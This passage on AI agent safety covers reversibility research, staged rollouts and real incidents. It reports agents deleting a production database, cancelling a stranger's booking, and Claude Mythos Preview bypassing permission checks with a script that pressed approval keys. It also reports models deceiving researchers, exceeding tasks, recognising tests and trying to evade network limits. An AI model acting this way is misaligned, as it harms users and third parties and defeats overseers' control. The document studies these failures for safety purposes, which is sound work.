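The PocketOS case is harder to reconstruct because the accounts conflict. PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, found a credential mismatch while working in a test environment. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane, the agent decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent one request to Railway, the company's hosting provider. The request deleted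 the live database within nine seconds.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know it could delete a database. Crane says that Railway's tokens couldn't be narrowed. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens did exist, covering a single workspace, project or environment, but that this one covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice clear. Crane and Abdelwahab agree that the token gave far more access than the job needed.

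They differ more about the backups. Crane wrote that Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, so the deletion destroyed both, and that the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. Abdelwahab says that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of disaster. Crane posted before Railway recovered the database, so the post describes what a customer could see at the time. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane and Railway both say the data is back.

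Crane and Railway both say that the agent used a Railway token and made a single request. Some later retellings get this wrong. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent used a key for Amazon's cloud, then searched for the backups and deleted them too.

Getting the data back didn't undo all the harm. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether recovery was possible. On the Saturday, people arrived to collect cars they had booked, but the rental companies had no record of the bookings. PocketOS had put the three-month-old copy into use, which didn't match its payment provider's records, and newer customers were still paying for accounts that no longer existed in the database.

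Railway's website already gave users 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but deletions requested directly by a program took effect immediately. Another customer had deleted a live database the same way on 13 April. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent. If the disaster copies covered every customer, as Abdelwahab's account implies, that data may have been recoverable as well. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs, and now delays the deletion of backups too.

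### The gym's waiting list

An AI agent removed a stranger from the front of a gym's waiting list, and a backup would not have helped it undo this. Sharma (2026) reports in *AI agent hacks gym booking system* that the user, an employee of an Australian AI company, was running Claude through an agent program called OpenClaw. The agent had already found a way to book classes months earlier than the gym allowed. It told the user exactly what it had done to the stranger.

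The agent couldn't restore the stranger's place, but perhaps the gym's staff could have. If so, the action was only an inconvenience for the gym, at least until the class took place. The Australian government's cyber security agency recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly when they might affect other users (ASD, 2026).

The agent learned only after cancelling that the cancellation couldn't be undone. Before a tool call goes ahead, *POLAR* works out a sequence of actions that would undo it and shows that sequence to whoever approves the call. It rejects calls that score too low for reversibility. A check like this should have stopped the cancellation, if the system knew what the booking software allowed.

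### Agents that avoid irreversible actions

Researchers in reinforcement learning have tried to build this caution into the agent itself. In *Leave No Trace* (2017), Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues trained simulated robots both to do a task and to return to where they had started. Before each action, the software estimated how likely the robot was to get back afterwards. If the chance was too low, the robot abandoned the attempt and returned. As a result, people had to reset the robots less often.

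In *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), Nathan Grinsztajn and colleagues estimated reversibility without labelled examples. They trained a model to guess which of two moments from an agent's history came first. A broken vase always comes after an intact one, so if the order is easy to guess, there was probably an irreversible step in between. The method helped agents with Sokoban, a puzzle in which pushing a box into a corner can make the level impossible to solve. It can also raise false alarms. If an agent always does two harmless things in the same order, the second will look irreversible.

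Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed subtracting a penalty from the agent's reward whenever it closes off possibilities. Their measure, relative reachability, compares the situations the agent could still bring about after an action with those it could have brought about by doing nothing. In its simplest form,

penalty = (1/N) × Σ max(0, B(s) - A(s)).

Here N is the number of possible states, and the sum runs over every state s. B(s) is 1 if the agent could reach s after doing nothing and 0 if it couldn't. A(s) is defined the same way, but after the agent takes the action. The full version uses values between 0 and 1 to give less weight to states that take longer to reach.

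Suppose a folder holds two files, which an agent can delete but not recreate. The folder has four possible states: both files, only the first, only the second, or neither. If the agent does nothing, it can still reach all four. If it deletes the first file, it can no longer reach two of them, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. If freeing the disk space earns a reward of 1 and the designers multiply the penalty by 3, deleting the file scores 1 - 1.5 = -0.5, so the agent keeps it. If the agent can restore the file from a snapshot, all four states stay within reach, the penalty is zero, and deleting scores 1.

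If the result of an agent's action is always compared with the starting state, the agent also loses reward when someone else deletes a file, which gives it a reason to stop them. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the result of each action with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at that moment.

Attainable utility preservation, from Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli, replaces the list of states with a set of extra goals. The penalty grows with any change in how well the agent could pursue those goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues that an action that greatly affects many other goals probably also affects what people really want. The penalty applies to gains as well as losses, which matters for unauthorised expansion. If an agent picks up an administrator's password, relative reachability gives no penalty,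 because the agent can still reach every state it could before. Attainable utility preservation penalises the agent because the password would help with many goals. In later tests on SafeLife, a game with fragile patterns that an agent can easily wreck, the method reduced side effects even with a single, randomly generated extra goal.

These formulas don't transfer directly to language-model agents because nobody can list every state of the internet. *Calibrating Conservatism* adapts attainable utility preservation by allowing any scoring method in place of exact values. It also adjusts the strength of the penalty during use, which gives a formal guarantee on how often the agent breaks the rules. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) instead limits the chance that an agent takes any irreversible action before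 its task ends. It builds a filter from one scripted agent's logs, then tests the same filter on that agent and three language models. A filter that works across models could be useful to operators, who often replace the model but keep the tools.

### When reversibility misleads

All these methods depend on a correct judgement of what people can undo, and language models often get this wrong. Replit's agent said a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked. When Crane asked for an explanation, the PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. An explanation produced afterwards is weak evidence of what went wrong, but this one fits the sequence of events.

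Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, tested a subtler kind of irreversibility, in which reading a fact makes it unchangeable. In 60 artificial worlds, an agent could read records and then travel back in time once to change something, but it couldn't change any fact it had already read. In a quarter to three-quarters of episodes, four of the five models read a record that locked the fact they needed to change. For three of those four, a one-sentence reminder prevented a third to a half of these errors, and repeating it on every record prevented most of them. The models could work out the consequence of reading a record, but usually didn't unless prompted at the right moment.

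An agent can also make its own mistake worse while trying to repair it. An engineer who has studied automated incident response told TechTarget that agents may compound a first error with further actions (*When AI agents go rogue*, 2026). This is a reason to stop an agent after a serious mistake and let a person run the recovery.

Reversible actions can make a later action irreversible. If an agent deletes the only three copies of a file one at a time, someone can undo each of the first two deletions by duplicating a remaining copy, but the third is permanent. Relative reachability does not penalise the first two deletions, even though they removed the backups that would have made the third reversible.

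Similarly, an agent that reads a private file and then fetches a web page can send the file's contents out in the web address. Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore treats any outgoing request as irreversible once the agent has read data, unless the operator has approved the destination. They applied this rule to recordings of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The rule would have paused the harmful action in all 29 attacks where they could identify one, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that requires approval before any change. All 11 extra catches came from treating web reads as possible leaks. Over 1,209 harmless runs, the rule added only nine requests for approval to the simpler rule's 1,895.

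Agents can also become careless when their actions are easy to undo. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents whose tools gave them incomplete information. When the action was reversible, four of 13 agents went ahead more often in one set-up, by 21 to 44 percentage points, and three did so in another, by 29 to 38 points. Taking more chances is reasonable when mistakes do less harm, but enough extra mistakes can cancel the benefit. If an undo function repairs 95 percent of errors but the agent makes 20 times as many, the permanent damage is the same as it was without the function.

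Somebody also has to notice the error while it can still be undone. In one version of the test with a reversible action, 12 agents went ahead despite the missing information, and 11 of them told the user that information was missing in at most half of the runs in which they acted. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, the company's cheaper paid plan keeps seven days of history for a live database, so a user who notices a bad change later than that can't roll it back.

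## Testing before release and rolling out in stages

A mistake is easier to notice and repair when a new system starts small. In a staged rollout, the developer gives the system to a few users, or gives it narrow permissions, and widens its use only if it behaves well.

### How a stage limits harm

In each stage, the developer gives the new version to some users, observes what happens and decides whether to continue. Without that observation, staging only delays the full release. If something has gone wrong, the developer rolls back, returning those users to the previous version.

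The harm that a faulty version does before someone stops it is roughly

s × r × f × t × h.

Here s is the share of users exposed, r is the number of actions the system would take per hour if everyone used it, f is the chance that an action fails, t is the number of hours before someone detects the fault and stops the system, and h is the harm per failure.

Suppose an agent takes a million actions an hour at full release, and one in 100,000 goes wrong and costs $500. If the operator needs ten hours to detect and stop the fault, a full release causes 100 failures and costs $50,000, while a release to 1 percent of users causes one failure and costs $500.

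This comparison makes the small stage look better than it is, because rarer failures take longer to notice. The agent fails every six minutes on average at full release, but only every ten hours with 1 percent of users. If the operator notices the fault at the third failure and then needs ten hours to stop the system, the full release causes about 103 failures and the small stage about four. The small stage is still far safer, but it has to last long enough for the operator to notice the fault. The third failure takes 30 hours on average, and a developer that widens the release after one day has a 57 percent chance of doing so before that failure happens.

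The formula also assumes that harm adds up, so that a small stage does little damage. That is not reassuring if a single failure is unacceptable. Suppose one action in a million causes a catastrophe. In 30 hours with 1 percent of users, the agent takes 300,000 actions, which gives a 26 percent chance of catastrophe in the first stage. The developer would then discover the flaw only through the loss it wanted to avoid. Staging can still help if harmless warning signs come first and people act on them. OpenAI had about two months of such signs before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

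The number of users is a poor measure of exposure for an agent that can reach the internet. Anthropic's hacking tests had no users, and the models still broke into real organisations. Giving such an agent to 1 percent of users limits how often it acts, but it can still harm people and organisations outside that group.

### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a tester runs a system n times and sees no failure. By the earlier formula for independent attempts, the chance of this clean result is (1 - p)^n, where p is the chance that a run fails. To find the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible, the tester can set this chance to 5 percent and solve for p. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about -3, so for small p the answer is about

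3/n.

This is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. The table compares it with the chance of catching a failure that happens once in 23,500 runs.

| Number of runs | Upper bound if none fails | Chance of seeing a 1-in-23,500 failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 4 percent |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 35 percent |
| 70,000 | 1 in 23,333 | 95 percent |

In Anthropic's review, six of 141,006 runs were affected, or about one in 23,500. This rate is only an illustration, because the affected runs were clustered. Four of them hit the same company, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

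Repeating the same exercises weakens a test in the same way. Suppose a tester runs 70 exercises 1,000 times each, for 70,000 runs in total, and the model misbehaves only in a kind of exercise that makes up 1 percent of those it will meet. There is about a 50 percent chance that none of the 70 exercises is of that kind. More repetitions don't change that chance, so the tester needs a wider variety of exercises.

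A system that passes a long test without a failure can still fail many times in use. If people run the system a million times a day, 70,000 test runs without a failure are compatible with up to 43 failures a day. AISI paid about $10 for each of its long runs. At that price, the test would cost about $700,000, and a new version of the model would need another test.

A method that needs fewer tests is to recreate the conditions in which failures are common. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026. It took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack, and added tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56 percent of tests, and that Astra never did. Because the older model failed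 so often, a few dozen runs are enough to show a real improvement. They can't show that the new rate is negligible, since 100 runs without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of 3 percent. The method also tests only for dangers that somebody has already thought of.

### Knight Capital and CrowdStrike

A staged rollout of ordinary software can still fail if it leaves out a step. Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, released new code in stages but lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The best account is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the SEC, which regulates US securities markets.

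From 27 July 2012, Knight copied new code onto a few of its order-sending servers each day to prepare for a New York Stock Exchange programme that opened on 1 August. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched the old code on. In 2005 Knight had also moved the function that notified the old code when an order was complete, without retesting it.

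On 1 August seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders to the market without recording that it had already filled them. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades totalling 397 million shares.

Knight installed its new code in stages but hardly observed how it behaved. Customers couldn't use the new programme before 1 August, so the code presumably had no real orders to process while Knight was installing it. All eight servers then received their first real orders on the same morning. An internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old code, starting about an hour and a half before the market opened. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

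Returning to the previous version is safe only if that version still works. While orders were still going out, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which made the problem worse because the old code on those servers started sending extra orders too.

Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained trades piled up. The limit might have stopped the losses, but Knight hadn't connected it to the software that sent the orders. A monitoring screen showed the growing positions but not the limit. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the first case that the SEC (2013) brought under its rule on controlling the risks of market access.

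The security company CrowdStrike released some kinds of changes in stages, but not all. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers running its software. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that 8.5 million devices were affected, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Many of them belonged to organisations that run critical services.

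The update made CrowdStrike's software look for a 21st piece of data when it had only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why tests had missed this. The test cases accepted any value in the 21st position, so the software never had to read it. The program that checked updates before release was also built on the assumption that there would be 21 values. Four earlier updates of the same type had worked, which added to the company's confidence, but none had used the 21st value either, so they could not have revealed the fault.

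CrowdStrike released changes to its program code first on its own computers, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the update that crashed Windows computers counted as configuration data, so the company released it without those stages. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. This protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but didn't restart the ones that had crashed. Ten days later, about 99 percent of the usual number of Windows machines were online.

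Staging works best against a fault like CrowdStrike's, because a crash is quick and obvious. If the company had started with 1 percent of the affected machines, about 85,000 would have crashed, and it could have stopped there. CrowdStrike now sends such updates to a small test group, known as a canary, and then to successively larger groups, waiting and collecting data after each step.

A developer may test a new model for weeks and then change a configuration setting, such as a token cap, a network rule or a list of permitted tools, for every agent at once. Since accidental expansion usually starts with a wrong setting, changes to these settings need a staged rollout as much as new models do.

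### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

AI developers now release their most capable models in stages by limiting who may use them. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, for defensive security work. The model's *System Card* (2026), a report on its abilities and safety tests, explained that it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

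About 50 partners had access at first. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that about 150 more would get it once they met its security requirements. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws. Besides providing information about the model, a stage like this can reduce the harm done by each later misuse if partners repair those flaws before attackers get a similar model.

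People outside the first group allowed to use Mythos seem to have gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model. Citing Bloomberg, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that they were a few members of a private online chat group, one of whom worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from another company. They reportedly still had access more than two weeks after the announcement.

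The group reportedly didn't use the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's system and had found no evidence that the activity had spread further (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*). The known harm was therefore small, but the case shows that a count of partners can be misleading. David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. To estimate s in the formula, a developer has to count the people and systems that hold working credentials, including those at its contractors.

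### OpenAI's Astra models

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra shows how a company's framework can affect a rollout. On 7 August 2026 the company said it couldn't rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities. It expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

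By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for severe risks, a model is at this level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Such a model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient.

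Two days later OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations. Paying users and developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI also staged access by capability, keeping the most advanced hacking abilities limited to a smaller group of testers.

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. But in internal tests it disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Gangwar (2026) summarises in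 *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date. A good result for one version is evidently weak evidence about the next, even when the two share a name. The cancellation is also the clearest public example of a developer reaching the decision step and choosing to stop, at a commercial cost.

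Company frameworks leave release decisions to the company. OpenAI decided both that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company to publish an updated risk analysis when it releases a much more capable model. Anthropic notes that the policy didn't require it to restrict the release of Mythos Preview, so the company made that decision on its own judgement.

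### Testing and internal use as deployment

A model can cause harm long before its release, because developers train it on machines connected to their networks, test it against live software and let their staff use it. Anthropic used Mythos Preview heavily for coding, generating data and other agent work. Anthropic's risk assessment considers how a model with that much access could harm the company, such as by altering the results of safety research.

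Anthropic staff began using an early version of the model on 24 February, six weeks before the restricted release. The company had previously allowed internal use as soon as tests during training looked good enough. This time, it first held the model back from its internal coding agents for 24 hours while a small team tested it. They ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel, including a replay of a week of real requests from the company's coding agents. The team found no sign that the model had harmful goals of its own and recommended going ahead.

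The review missed the worst behaviour. During internal use, Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, it stopped similar ones belonging to every other user, despite warnings to be careful. It also published internal code on a public site, which the user hadn't wanted. In another case, software blocked the model from starting a second agent without permission checks. The model then started the agent with normal permissions and wrote a script that pressed the approval key whenever a check appeared.

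Anthropic later concluded that the tests hadn't put enough pressure on the model in long sessions, partly because the 24-hour limit encouraged the team to focus on the most obvious failures. The tests could also miss many of the worst behaviours because they are rare. Attempts to get round restrictions appeared in fewer than one in 10,000 of the monitored responses, and clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than one in 500,000. A tester needs about 1.5 million responses to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 500,000. Anthropic still thinks the review was worth doing and plans to repeat it for future models.

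The model had already shown some warning signs in training, where it tried to get round network restrictions in about 0.05 percent of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01 percent. These rates are small, but training includes so many episodes that the model may have succeeded many times.

Developers can also train in stages and undo training that goes wrong. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model began writing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that had never mentioned one. Anthropic had kept a copy of the model from before the notes began, so it lost no more training than that. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed certain larger runs for longer, until stricter security was in place. OpenAI now also has an alignment test that can block a model from internal use.

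The law covers this period unevenly. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, requires large developers to publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight. They also have to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of these risks, by default every three months. But they don't need the state's approval to use a model internally, so they can start well before the state hears about the risks. They have to publish a report on an individual model only when they make it available to others.

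The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies mainly once a company has put a model on the EU market. It exempts earlier research, testing and development, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. That phrase refers to planned trials, so it probably doesn't cover a sandbox test that reaches the internet by mistake. An explanatory passage in the Act says the duties on model developers shouldn't apply to purely internal uses that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. It's debatable whether this exception covers an agent that writes code for a commercial product.

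The Act also requires developers of the most capable models on the market to assess serious risks that arise from development. This duty may not cover a model that a company uses only internally. California's law is therefore clearer than the Act about a model like Mythos Preview during its six weeks of internal use.

### Failures that stages miss

Some failures take longer to notice than any rollout stage lasts. One of Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for about seven months. If a developer widens access every two weeks, a fault like this will reach everyone before anyone notices it. Adding users will not necessarily reveal it sooner, because the delay comes from nobody looking in the right place.

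Other failures depend on how many agents are running. The message board that OpenAI's agents built was useful to them because many agents could read it and add to it. A thousand agents can form 499,500 pairs, but a 1 percent stage with ten agents can form only 45, so it may not show how the full group would behave together. Testing many copies in a closed environment is a better way to look for such problems than starting with a handful of copies on the internet.

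A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and, in about 29 percent of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, found signs that the model was privately considering whether it was being tested. Anthropic thinks the rate is low enough for the tests to be informative, especially alongside other evidence. That seems reasonable for common behaviour but is less reassuring for rare behaviour, since the remaining 71 percent could easily contain too few of the situations that matter. The 24-hour review included a version of the model in which Anthropic had suppressed awareness of being tested, which is a useful check if the suppression works.

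People can also ignore what a stage reveals. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, which left those environments in use for longer. A developer can reduce this problem by deciding before a stage begins which results will stop it, because it's harder to explain away a result after promising to act on it.

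Commercial pressure shortens the stages of a release. A few days with selected organisations, as Astra had, may reveal a crash or an obvious misuse, but is unlikely to reveal a problem that takes weeks to notice. Competition also limits how much time a careful developer can give defenders by restricting access. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. Anthropic has since called for a verifiable way for the industry to coordinate its pace. Such an agreement would help most with the failures that take longest to appear, because a company acting alone has the least reason to wait for them.

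### Checking resource limits before deployment

Testing a model's behaviour doesn't show whether the limits around the model work. Anthropic and OpenAI learned this from tests that were supposed to stay within closed environments. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) recommends that evaluators list an agent's tools, credentials and routes to the outside before a run, test those routes, keep the records, and decide who can pause the run and who will notify others. Anthropic asks its outside testers for similar checks. This advice and the failures at Knight and CrowdStrike suggest the following procedure.

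1. Write down the intended limit on each resource, including compute, running time, copies, money and network access. Put the boundaries that the agent needs to know into its instructions.
2. List everything the agent can reach, including credentials shared with other programs and services that can reach the internet on its behalf. Keep the key for running the model outside the agent's environment.
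3. Try to exceed each limit from inside. Request one server too many, start one copy too many, and try to connect to a forbidden address. The request should fail, and the record should show which control stopped it.
4. Have the model read the configuration for weaknesses and then try to escape under supervision. Tell it to stop and report if it succeeds. Do this offline and at length, because the real runs may number in the thousands.
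5. Confirm that the agent can complete its task within the limits, and that it can quit if it can't.
6. Break a rule on purpose and measure how long the monitor takes to alert a person. Give the monitor the same written limits as the agent, so that it knows what counts as a violation.
7. Rehearse the shutdown. Stop every copy, cancel the credentials, and delete any servers or accounts that the agent has created elsewhere. Then restore the previous version and check that it still works.
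8. Repeat the relevant checks whenever a setting changes, and introduce the new setting in stages.

The shutdown rehearsal should involve the people who will be on duty and take place at an hour when they would normally be asleep. They need to know in advance when they may disconnect the system without asking anyone. Knight's engineers had no such guidance and spent the 45 minutes looking for the fault while the system kept trading.

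The rehearsal also lets the developer measure the delay in the formula. In the earlier example, the operator needed ten hours to stop the agent after noticing the third failure, and a full release caused about 103 failures. If practice cuts that delay to one hour, the same release causes about 13 failures.
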